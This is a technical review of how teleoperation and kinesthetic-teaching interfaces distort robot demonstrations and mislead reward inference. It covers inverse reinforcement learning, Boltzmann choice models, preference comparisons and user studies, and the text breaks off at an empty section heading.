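# Learning what people want from robot demonstrations spoiled by hard teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching

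## What a poor demonstration is, and what it is meant to teach

A person can program a robot arm by showing it a task instead of writing code. Researchers call this learning from demonstration. It assumes that someone who knows the right motion can also make the robot perform it, which is often false. Suppose a person at a keyboard wants the robot's gripper to pass a box, stay low over the table and stop at a marked spot. She could easily trace the path with a finger, but on the keyboard she has to assemble it from separate key presses, and the robot records a motion that swings high and wide around the box.

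In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues gave fifteen people almost exactly this task on a Fetch robot, whose arm can move in seven independent ways. Many participants struggled even after time to practise with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." More experience may not solve this. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), five people who had all used keyboard control before still had trouble rotating the gripper. In a second test, seven people steering a robot hand with a phone took 74 seconds on average for six pick-and-place moves, while a person doing the same moves by hand, at a pace suited to teaching, took 23 seconds. Some of that gap must come from the robot hand itself, regardless of who steers it.

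The problem persists despite better robots. Rayyan and colleagues point out that robot policies trained on large and varied datasets still need new demonstrations when they move to a new robot, and that end users must supply them.

A demonstration is a robot motion that a person produces to show the desired behaviour. It is recorded as a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in the motion. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) compares the two main ways of producing demonstrations on a robot. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot through a keyboard, joystick, headset or second arm. This keeps the person at a safe distance but requires more equipment and usually some training. In kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the robot's arm through the motion by hand while its joint sensors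 record. This needs no equipment besides the robot, but a heavy arm is tiring to push, and pushing it adds noise to the recording.

Interface-caused error is the difference between the motion a person meant to show and the motion the interface let them produce. A demonstration can also look poor for other reasons. The person may not know the task, so the motion they intend is wrong and no interface could fix it. They may want something the designer didn't expect, so a motion that looks odd is correct. Or they may know the motion and be able to produce it, but not make the effort.

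*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) points out that the way a person acts reflects both what they prefer and how well they know the task. A single recording does not separate the two. People's habits can also differ from what they want a robot to do. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cite research which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, even an accurate recording of someone's driving would show a more aggressive style than they want from the car.

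The best evidence that interfaces cause much of the trouble with poor demonstrations comes from studies that keep the tasks fixed and change the device. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten participants worked through five tasks with the same time budget for each interface. They produced 481 successful demonstrations when they guided the arm directly, 151 with the phone system from *TeleDex*, and 28 with AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's hand by camera. Direct guidance was the system under development in that study, so the exact ratio calls for some caution, but a change in people's intentions is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference. The best device can also depend on the task. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026), a virtual-reality controller worked better for pushing buttons and a 3D mouse for turning a knob.

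Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, examined the role of task knowledge. Their eight participants first did the tasks themselves, one-handed, and then taught the robot by kinesthetic guidance, joystick and hand gesture. When the robot failed while replaying the recordings, the cause was usually a manipulation error and seldom a misunderstanding of the goal. Slipped grasps and misaligned probes are well explained by difficulty with the interface, but the errors also included missing final placements, some of which could be due to forgetting.

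### Copying a motion or inferring its purpose

The damage a clumsy motion does depends on what the method learns from it. Imitation learning copies the behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy (a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next) by making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function, which gives each motion a score that the person was presumably trying to make high. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for motions that score well.

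Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recording, including every hesitation. If keyboard control sent the gripper wide of the box, the trained policy goes wide of the box too. This fault is at least easy to recognise, because it looks like the demonstration. However, *Physical AI* (2026) notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters.

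IRL learns a reward from the demonstrations instead of copying them. *SPLASH!* (2025) argues that a learned reward that captures the demonstrator's true intentions can lead to an optimal policy even when the demonstrations were suboptimal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that a reward is also useful because designers often do not know the environment in which the robot will work. With a reward, the robot can plan for that environment, where a copied policy may not fit.

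IRL treats the motion as evidence about what the person values. If the keyboard forces her to take a detour, IRL interprets it as a sign that she dislikes being near the box. Hong and colleagues describe this problem with an operator unfamiliar with the controls, whose behaviour leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. An error in the reward can then produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In the Fetch study, IRL in several cases put too much weight on avoiding collisions. In one test scene, where the obstacle was closer to the robot than in the training scene, the robot did not even try to reach the goal.

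Palan and colleagues describe that failure as overfitting to the training scene, and they expect more varied scenes and better-chosen features to help. Their study did not isolate the keyboard as the cause, but it does show how an inferred preference can go unnoticed in the scene where the person taught the robot and then dominate the robot's behavior in another.

### One rule for demonstrations and comparisons

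The usual model of reward in this work is linear. A designer chooses features, which are measured properties of the motion, and adds each one up along the trajectory. Reward weights say how much the person cares about each feature:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) = Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

ξ is the trajectory, φ gives the features of one state and action, Φ is their sum over the whole motion, and w is the list of weights. In the simulated Fetch task, the features were the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. The designer supplies the features, so the robot only has to learn w. Palan and colleagues limit the length of w to at most 1.

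In an invented example, the person at the keyboard has weights of −0.8 on distance from the goal, −0.3 on height and 0.5 on distance from the box. Someone who cared mainly about the box might have weights of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.9.

| Motion | Distance from goal | Height | Distance from box | Reward under her weights | Reward under box-averse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she meant | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.15 | 0.85 |
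| The one the keyboard gave | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.75 | 1.45 |

The keyboard motion is the worse of the two by her own standards but the better by the other person's. Only the feature sums count here, so a detour that changes them does harm, but a tremor that left them unchanged would not.

To get from a motion back to the weights, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

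P(ξ | w, C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)), summing over every ξ′ in C

C is the choice set, the trajectories the person could have picked. The denominator makes the probabilities add to one. The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly the choice favours higher reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the choice as random at β = 0 and approaching perfect as β goes to infinity.

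Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one rule covers many kinds of human feedback, and the two that matter here differ only in C. For a demonstration, the rule treats the person as having chosen from all possible trajectories. For a comparison, a question in which the person picks the better of two or more shown trajectories, C holds just the ones on show. With two of them,

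P(ξ₁ | w) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

Either way, the learner starts with a prior, which is its probability distribution over weights before the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the probability that the rule gives to what the person did, then rescales the result to get the posterior.

Suppose that the two motions in the table were the only ones possible, and that the learner initially considered the two sets of weights equally likely. At β = 1, the keyboard motion has a probability of 0.35 under her true weights and 0.65 under the box-averse weights, so one demonstration shifts the odds to 1.8 to 1 in favour of the wrong weights. At β = 5, the odds are 20 to 1. Five demonstrations at β = 1, all pushed wide in the same way, also give 20 to 1, so more data with the same error makes the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

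The choice set, C, matters just as much. If the keyboard could not produce the motion she meant, C should contain only the motion it did produce. Every set of weights then gives that motion a probability of 1, so the demonstration should not change the odds between them. Jeon and colleagues warn in general terms that the designer may get the choice set wrong, because nobody observes it, and that the inferred reward may suffer as a result.

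The rule itself is open to dispute. One common argument for the exponential form assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that this assumption does not imply the exponential form when there are only two options, as is usual in comparisons. We can also infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices, so a value such as β = 5 is meaningless unless the scale is fixed. For spoiled demonstrations, the more serious objection is that the rule assumes people err at random, making errors less often when they lose more reward, whereas an awkward interface can push everyone's errors in the same direction.

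Hong and colleagues studied how much a wrong model of the person affects the inferred reward. They proved that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small mismatch between the assumed and the real person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof requires the mismatch to fall exactly on the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also showed that if the probability of each action varies smoothly enough with the reward parameters (the formal condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average mismatch. This bound is reassuring about slight misjudgements of how the robot responds, but it guarantees much less when keyboard control distorts the whole motion, because the mismatch is then already large.

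### Judging a motion instead of producing it

Comparisons avoid the interface. The robot performs two motions, and the person watches and picks one. Palan and colleagues argue that this is easier than giving a full-length demonstration through clunky controls, and that the answer reflects how the person wants the robot to behave, because she is watching the robot rather than her own driving. In the invented example, she would see the two motions side by side and probably pick the one she had meant. If β is 5 for her answers and 1 for her keyboard control, one such answer changes the odds from 1.8 to 1 against her true weights to 11 to 1 in their favour.

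She gives up information by comparing trajectories instead of demonstrating. As Bıyık and colleagues note, a choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit. The information in an answer is the learner's uncertainty about what she will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her weights. An answer provides a full bit only if both choices look equally likely to the learner beforehand and she is certain which she prefers. With an even prior, the comparison in the example yields about 0.72 bits at β = 5 and only 0.06 at β = 1. Fifteen perfect comparisons could at best single out one of 32,768 equally likely reward functions. A demonstration is selected from a much larger set of trajectories, so it can provide more than one bit, although a bad one misleads the learner.

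Comparisons can also be hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car asking whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range neatly, but no passenger could answer it. One participant in the Fetch study found it "tricky" to understand the comparison questions. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and participants did not rate DemPref, which combined one demonstration with fifteen comparisons, as significantly easier to use than IRL from five demonstrations.

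The sensible first step, before any learning, is to find out why a demonstration went wrong, because a person who wants something unusual needs a different response from one who is struggling with the controls. The next is to reduce the error at its source, through a better interface or better practice. The remaining demonstrations then serve as a rough prior, held only as confidently as their quality justifies, and comparisons correct it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that taking demonstrations first yields at least as much information as taking comparisons first, under the Boltzmann rule and when each comparison is chosen for its expected information. Finally, the people who taught the robot check the result by watching it work, preferably in a scene where they did not teach it.

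## How teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching distort a motion

Every interface makes some motions easy and others hard. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, treat this as a property of the device. Joystick-style controllers, for instance, make it easy to move in straight lines. Because a person's intended motion passes through the interface before the robot records it, the same device tends to distort different people's recordings in similar ways. These distortions are easy to overlook because many of the motions still complete the task.

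### Steering the robot from outside

A gripper's pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. If each key press changes only one of them, a diagonal motion has to be made in separate steps along each axis. With equal distances to cover along two axes, this path is 41% longer than the straight line, and with three axes it is 73% longer. The order of the steps also affects the path. Someone who raises the gripper, carries it across the table and then lowers it keeps it high for the whole crossing, even if she wanted it low. Vanc and colleagues saw this segmentation in their joystick trajectories, where participants had to split each motion into separate translations and rotations and sometimes had to think about which button to press.

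Many arms have seven joints, one more than a gripper pose requires, so the elbow can be in many places for the same pose. The operator usually commands only the gripper, and an inverse kinematics solver (software that finds joint angles for a requested pose) sets the elbow. The joint recording then contains elbow movement that the operator didn't choose. If the features include the distance between the whole arm and a box, the learner will attribute the solver's elbow position to the operator's preferences.

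When there are more things to control than inputs, one stick has to do several jobs and the operator has to switch between modes. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, measured how much this slows operators on a robot with two arms, a waist, a head and a mobile base. The team has more than 200,000 hours of collected data, but its controlled tests used few operators. When operators used hand controllers to move every body part, they took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. The median fell to 26.7 seconds when software moved the waist, and to 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the head and base.

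Mode switching leaves pauses in the recording, followed by movement of one body part at a time. The interface may not be the cause of this pattern, because in the team's logs novices tend to move one part at a time anyway, while experienced operators overlap their motions more often.

The mapping from hand to gripper causes different problems. A 3D mouse, often called a SpaceMouse after the best-known product, is a small knob that the operator pushes, lifts and twists to set the gripper's velocity. Pushing it further makes the gripper move faster. A handheld virtual-reality (VR) controller usually makes the gripper copy the hand's movement.

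Velocity control works well for long, steady motions but poorly for sudden ones. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) asked 25 people to flip an object in a pan, which takes a sharp turn of the wrist. Nobody managed it with the SpaceMouse. The researchers attribute this to the device's smoothed velocity output, which flattens the impulse into a uniform motion. A recording made this way would look gentle even if the person didn't care about gentleness.

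Copying the operator's hand is limited by how far a human wrist can turn. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, participants had to turn knobs 180 degrees. With the VR controller, this took large or broken-up wrist motions, and the gripper easily drifted off the knob's axis. Many systems let the operator disengage the controller, move the hand back to a comfortable position and engage again. Researchers call this clutching, and each clutch adds a pause. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues found rotation in VR unintuitive because they constantly had to reset the controller this way.

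Operators can also lose track of which way the gripper will move. In *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, Smith and Kennedy (2024) set up a SpaceMouse on one robot so that translations were relative to the robot's base and rotations were relative to the gripper. Once the gripper has turned, a twist that used to tilt it forwards may tilt it sideways. Smith and Kennedy suspect that the SpaceMouse gets harder to use as the gripper moves away from its initial frame of reference. When operators guess the direction wrong, they leave a short movement the wrong way and a reversal in the demonstration.

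Delay causes reversals as well. The operator sees where the gripper was a moment ago, overshoots, waits for the picture to catch up and comes back. In a simulated reaching test, Maniformer timed how long operators took to reach a 2-centimetre target with different delays added to the controls. They averaged about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds, over ten trials per condition. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds made little further difference.

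Some filters that smooth the operator's input took less than 0.01 milliseconds to run but made the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain frequencies, so a faster computer may not reduce this lag. Because of the lag, a designer who filters out hand tremor can introduce overshoot.

Missing depth and touch cues matter most near a surface. In the *DexDirect* study, people using the camera-based system AnyTeleop failed every attempt to erase a word from a whiteboard or type three letters on a keyboard. Video showed them struggling to control the robot hand's distance from the board, so contact was too weak or unstable. On the keyboard, the delayed response turned brief presses into repeated ones.

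An operator who can't feel contact can also push much too hard. A door can only move along the arc its hinge allows, but a stiff position controller keeps pushing toward the commanded path even when that path leaves the arc. In the Maniformer experiments, opening a door this way produced a peak force of 120.5 newtons, against 34.6 newtons with a controller that yields to contact. Over 30 trials, the stiff controller succeeded 83% of the time and the yielding one 100%. The two did equally well at stacking blocks, which involves little contact. The forces come from representative trajectories, not averages, so they give only a rough idea of the difference, but they do show that a recording can contain a large force that the operator neither intended nor felt.

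Operators can't feel the arm's joint limits when teleoperating. In one task, Li and colleagues had participants use the arm to pick up a glass and turn it upside down, which takes the arm close to those limits. The participants' trajectories spread widely when they teleoperated the arm but overlapped when they moved it by hand.

### Moving the arm by hand

Kinesthetic teaching removes the mapping and the delay and lets the person feel contact, but she has to move a machine that may be heavy. Most arms have a mode called gravity compensation, in which the motors carry the arm's weight. It is only as accurate as the robot's model of itself. Before anyone could guide the arm in *DexDirect*, the researchers had to estimate the direction of gravity, the mass and balance of the attached hand, and the friction in the joints. If the mass estimate is too low, the arm sinks when the person relaxes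 her grip. Any remaining friction makes the arm stick and then jump, which spoils small, careful movements the most. Gravity compensation doesn't reduce inertia, so a fast swing is still hard to stop.

How much kinesthetic teaching distorts a motion depends on who is pushing the robot. In *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*, Dall'Alba and Boriero (2025) had 20 people with varying physical characteristics program assembly tasks by gamepad and by hand. The gamepad minimised the influence of these differences. Motions made by hand were longer, had more waypoints and involved larger contact forces. Two people who want the same motion may therefore record different ones because one is taller or stronger.

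A person can't hold every joint of a seven-joint arm at once, so when they grip the wrist, the elbow swings wherever the push sends it. Vanc and colleagues point out that a user can complete the immediate movement but leave the arm in a configuration bad for replay or for the next part of the task. The signs are a joint close to its limit, or a large elbow movement while the gripper hardly moves.

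The operator also has to attend to the gripper. In Smith and Kennedy's study, participants pushed the arm but opened and closed the gripper with a game controller or the buttons on a SpaceMouse. *DexDirect* requires both hands, because the operator pushes the arm with the left while a webcam tracks the fingers of the right.

The way a motion is recorded matters even when the person holds the arm. In 2012 Akgun and colleagues compared continuous trajectories with keyframes, which are separate poses that the person marks along the way. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, the choice affected both the quality of the data and the user's experience. Keyframes leave out any hesitation between poses, but they also leave out timing and any deliberate curve that the person did not mark.

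Force is especially hard to record while a person is holding the arm. Suppose she presses the gripper down on the pump of a soap dispenser and holds it there. The pump pushes up as hard as she pushes down, so the two forces cancel at the gripper. Sensors in the joints measure the combined effect of outside forces, so they register almost no contact however hard she presses. If she pushes at the elbow instead, they register a mixture of her push and the pump's. A sensor between her hand and the tool, or on the robot's fingertips, avoids this problem because only the contact force passes through it.

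Even a perfect record of position would not be enough. Many controllers act like a spring, pulling the gripper towards a commanded position with more force the further away it is. In an invented example, the controller has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the pump resists like a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the person pressed it down 15 millimetres. If the robot uses her recorded position as its command, it stops at 5 millimetres, where the controller and the pump both exert 5 newtons. To reach 15 millimetres, it needs a command of 45 millimetres, a position she never showed.

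Li and colleagues ran into this problem with a hand-sanitizer dispenser. When the robot replayed the recorded positions, it didn't press hard enough. They had no force sensor, so they replayed the motion a second time with a correction based on the first attempt's error. This worked, but it doubled the replay time and made the recorded actions very jerky.

They needed a replay in any case to get commands and clean images. The robot's controller is off while a person guides the arm, so there are no commands to record, and the person's hands get in the way of the camera. The alternative to a replay is to edit the person out of the images afterwards.

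Even a clear camera view may not show why an operator acted. The Maniformer team placed a block where the robot could not initially see it and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operators already knew where the block was, policies trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When the operators first had the robot lean over and look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. Anyone standing next to the robot can make this mistake, including kinesthetic teachers, who always stand there.

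### What the user studies measured

The study by Vanc and colleagues gives the most direct comparison of the three common ways of teaching. Their participants made 168 demonstrations on an electronic task board. The robot replayed each demonstration at least three times, except those that looked unsafe, which the researchers counted as failures. The table gives the replay success rate and the average length of a demonstration.

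| Task | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Hand gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 88.0%, 17.4 s | 99.2%, 26.1 s | 92.7%, 38.2 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83.0%, 19.5 s | 80.3%, 39.2 s | 72.2%, 41.6 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58.1%, 24.0 s | 53.1%, 65.3 s | 48.8%, 74.8 s |

The joystick did best on the peg, which mostly needed a straight downward grasp. The other two tasks required more control over orientation or contact, and kinesthetic teaching succeeded slightly more often on them and was much faster. With eight participants, a gap of three to five percentage points in success is weak evidence that one method is more reliable, but the gap in duration is much stronger evidence that kinesthetic teaching is faster on these tasks.

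Participants rated the mental demand of kinesthetic teaching at 1.7 and of the joystick at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the joystick was the least physically demanding. All of them found kinesthetic teaching easiest, although two would rather use gestures in future.

*DexDirect* (July 2026) reports a much larger advantage for moving the arm directly. Participants had one minute to practise each task, then two minutes (three for Jenga) to complete it as many times as they could. The times below cover only successful attempts.

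| Task | Direct guidance | Phone (*TeleDex*) | Camera (AnyTeleop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a Jenga block | 94%, 10.5 s | 69%, 49.8 s | 44%, 35.5 s |
| Unplug a USB connector | 95%, 5.9 s | 81%, 10.4 s | 39%, 17.8 s |
| Turn a platform and move a cube | 96%, 8.4 s | 85%, 22.0 s | 50%, 47.1 s |
| Erase a word on a whiteboard | 91%, 13.9 s | 56%, 39.1 s | 0% |
| Type three letters | 71%, 6.6 s | 32%, 17.5 s | 0% |

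The seventeenfold lead over AnyTeleop in successful demonstrations therefore reflects both faster attempts and a higher success rate. A minute of practice also favours the interface that is easiest to learn, so the gap might narrow with training. Time alone can mislead. In the Jenga row, successful attempts were faster with the camera than with the phone, but fewer camera attempts succeeded.

Mental demand fell from 3.2 with the phone to 1.8 with direct guidance, while physical demand rose from 2.7 to 3.2. The study changed the mapping, the delay and the sense of touch at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed to these differences.

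These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues on tasks that need force. They had one demonstrator, equally practised with each interface, record 100 demonstrations per interface and task, then trained a policy on each set and tested each policy 20 times. Policies trained on kinesthetic data did best at opening a drawer and flipping the glass, but did less well with the sanitizer dispenser. In *DexDirect*, direct guidance was clearly the best way to erase a whiteboard, which also takes steady pressure.

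The difference is when each study counted a success. *DexDirect* counted it while participants were still holding the arm and supplying the force. The researchers trained only one policy, which moved a cube in 18 of 20 attempts. We therefore don't know whether the whiteboard demonstrations would have worked without a person pushing. Feeling the contact helps a person make the right motion, but the recording can still omit the force that made it work.

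Dall’Alba and Boriero concluded that the gamepad gave better demonstrations than kinesthetic teaching, which appears to contradict Vanc and colleagues. Both studies found kinesthetic teaching faster, but they measured quality differently. Dall’Alba and Boriero used path length, number of waypoints and contact force, while Vanc and colleagues used whether the replay succeeded. A gamepad's analogue sticks can produce smooth straight lines, which would score well on Dall’Alba and Boriero's measures. However, a straight line is better only if the person wanted one, and if they meant to curve around a box, the shorter path would be a worse demonstration.

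Studies that compare VR controllers with 3D mice have also produced different results, mainly on rotation. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, 23 people had three minutes to push as many buttons or turn as many knobs as they could. They did better on buttons with the VR controller (by 0.96 standard deviations) and better on knobs with the 3D mouse (by 0.69). Participants could keep a knob turning with a small, steady twist of the mouse.

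Smith and Kennedy found nearly the reverse with a mixed-reality headset, which participants used to move a virtual gripper that the robot followed. Fifteen people did four short tasks on one robot, and another ten did two longer ones on a different robot. The SpaceMouse was faster for placing a game piece in a slot from above, but the headset was faster for putting a paper-towel roll on its holder, which involved a large rotation.

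The type of rotation probably explains this. Turning a knob means rotating about one fixed axis from a position that is already lined up. With the paper-towel roll, the gripper has to change orientation and then move accurately in the new one, which is when a SpaceMouse's directions become confusing. The two studies also used different headset systems and counted different things, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

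The speed a task requires also matters. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in success rate between VR and SpaceMouse on two slow tasks (94% against 84%, and 78% against 77%). VR succeeded more often on two fast tasks, with 31% against 0% on the pan flip and 51% against 33% on pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle. VR was faster on all four tasks, and 92% of participants preferred it.

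Participants always used VR first, so they had more practice when they used the SpaceMouse, but may also have been more tired. Zhou and colleagues conclude that VR gives higher-quality demonstrations, but they did not log the trajectories, so their evidence covers success, time and opinion, not the quality of the motions.

Smith and Kennedy also had participants always start with kinesthetic teaching, so that they could get to know the robot and the tasks. Kinesthetic teaching still had the highest success rates, although the researchers expected initial confusion to hurt its results. On the slot task, it was no faster than the SpaceMouse. The times reflect failures as well as speed, because the researchers assigned the full time limit to anyone who failed both attempts.

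A low threshold for success can also hide an interface's weaknesses. Rayyan and colleagues found that a phone was quicker than a SpaceMouse or keyboard for opening drawers and cabinets in simulation, but they counted a drawer as open once it had moved 15% of its range. This is a reasonable test of speed, but it reveals little about fine control.

No study here directly measured the error an interface causes. Success, time, path length and workload are substitutes for it. These measures are good at showing where people struggle, but much weaker at showing which preferences a learner would wrongly infer.

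### Random scatter and systematic distortion

Some interface-caused errors vary from one attempt to the next, and others push every attempt in the same direction. For one feature of a demonstration, such as the gripper's height, we can write

recorded value = intended value + b + εᵢ

where b is the systematic distortion and εᵢ is the random scatter in attempt i. If the scatter is independent between attempts, averages zero and has standard deviation σ, then the average of n demonstrations has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. More demonstrations shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

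In the invented box example, the person meant a height of 1.0 and the keyboard gave 2.0. Suppose the keyboard adds 1.0 on average, with a scatter of 0.5. Averaging twenty-five demonstrations instead of using one reduces the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) only from 1.12 to 1.00. With a linear reward, the Boltzmann rule and a fixed choice set, the demonstrations affect the posterior only through their average features and their number, so repeating the same error made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

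Jitter in hand tracking, or an overshoot that is as likely to go left as right, is mostly random. The staircase, the high crossing and the flattened impulse are systematic, and so is avoiding a difficult control. Several of Zhou and colleagues' participants complained about rotation with the SpaceMouse, and one called it "very unpredictable". A person who finds rotation difficult may stop using it and approach every object with the gripper at the same angle, even where she would naturally turn her wrist. Because the angle would be consistent across her demonstrations, a learner could easily mistake it for a preference.

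Workarounds can be counted as successes. Two participants in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* rubbed the side of the knob without turning it through 180 degrees, which inflated their scores. The researchers noticed and excluded them from that task, but an automatic success counter would have kept their demonstrations.

Scatter in position can also cause a systematic error in a feature such as path length. If the gripper moves 5 millimetres sideways for every 10 millimetres forwards, the path is 12% longer, whichever side it moves to. The position averaged over many attempts may be correct even though the path is too long in every attempt. Scatter also increases jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. It doesn't bias average height, because movements up and down cancel out. Whether more demonstrations help therefore depends on the features as well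 as the interface.

Maniformer tested how such errors carry over into a policy that copies demonstrations. It trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, with 0, 20, 50 or 80% of the demonstrations replaced by ones that contained pauses and detours. From the cleanest set to the worst, the average path grew by 0.215 metres in the demonstrations and by 0.194 metres in the policies' own motions, so the policies reproduced about 90% of the added length. They reproduced only about 45% of the added jerk. The policy trained on the worst set also took 29% longer to finish the task.

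This is expected if training averages out irregular movements and keeps recurring ones. The team tested only one policy model on one task, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Smoothing the recordings before training would reduce the jerk but leave most of the detour.

Errors that cancel out across a dataset can still do harm if they stay constant within each demonstration. In another test, the team shifted the recorded joint angles by fixed amounts that averaged zero over 100 demonstrations. The trained policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts at the precise part of a test-tube task, compared with 63% for a policy trained on unshifted data. The shifts imitated poor calibration rather than human error, but an operator who holds the controller at a slightly different angle each session could produce similar errors, constant within each recording but different between sessions.

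Adding more people helps with habits that differ between them, such as swinging wide or cutting corners, but not with a distortion that the same keyboard causes for everyone. A second interface can help with that if it distorts the motion differently. If the gripper crosses the table high under keyboard control and low when the same person moves the arm by hand, the height is unlikely to be something she wanted.

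## Telling trouble with the controls from a different intention

When a gripper swings wide around a box, the person controlling it may want the extra clearance, perhaps because the box is fragile, or she may want a tighter path but be unable to steer it. More recordings from the same keyboard won't tell us which is true, because a cautious person and a struggling one can both swing wide every time.

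### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all her skill, habits and mistakes. In robot teaching it would also cover the keyboard. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

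p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can produce π regardless of the reward function it is given. A wide swing is therefore compatible with the demonstrator wanting clearance, a tight path, or even a collision with the box.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more demonstrations can't help. Its conclusion depends on the further assumption that the observer knows nothing about the planner.

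IRL is also ambiguous in a more familiar way, because several reward functions usually fit the same policy even under a fixed model of how people behave (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If the person acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach doesn't work when the person makes errors of an unknown kind.

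Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and the planner just outputs her behaviour. Another is that she values every key press for its own sake and chose each one perfectly. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, and these two add almost nothing beyond that.

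Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't let us distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So the explanation that a person wants to avoid the box and is competent is about as simple as the explanation that they want to hit it and do everything backwards.

These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as how much detail it takes to describe human biases and how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The backwards planner is clearly absurd to anyone teaching a robot, but we can rule it out only because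 we already assume something about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call looks the same either way, but we could tell which it was if we knew how she made the decision.

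With a robot, part of the planner is a machine, so an engineer can read the key mapping, log each key press and measure the delay. If the keys move the gripper along one axis at a time, that explains the corners in the path without assuming the person preferred them.

We can also give the person a goal, so that the reward R is known and her behaviour provides evidence about the planner. To use that evidence to interpret demonstrations in which she chooses the goal herself, we have to assume that she makes the same kind of errors in both cases. We also need a model of those errors, and the three models below make different assumptions about where the errors come from.

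### Random error

The Boltzmann rule treats error as random. For n independent demonstrations, it gives

P(ξ₁, …, ξₙ | w) = exp(β Σᵢ R(ξᵢ)) / [Σ exp(β R(ξ′))]ⁿ

This treats each attempt as independent, which doesn't fit a keyboard that pushes every path wide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which repeated mistakes caused this kind of inference to go wrong.

Lowering β makes the learner less confident, but it doesn't correct the direction of the error. In the box example, the learner still favors the wrong weights by 1.06 to 1 at β = 0.1, and no positive β makes it favor the right ones.

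Measuring β instead of guessing it is still useful. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions in a grid world. The controls they used for the demonstrations were slippery. To test each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the other four. With demonstrations, this worked better than setting β to 1. It mattered less with comparisons, because people's answers were already close to optimal.

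When people can recognise a good path but can't produce one, the controls are a more likely cause than confusion about the goal. However, the study was small, and errors from slippery controls are probably closer to random than a keyboard detour is.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses simplicity to remove noise from robot demonstrations. For each recorded action, the method considers other actions the person may have intended, then looks for a policy that is confident about what to do in each state. This should help when a person steers left on one attempt and right on the next. But if she takes the same detour every time, the policy that copies it is already simple, so the method is unlikely to remove it.

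### Motions the person could not produce

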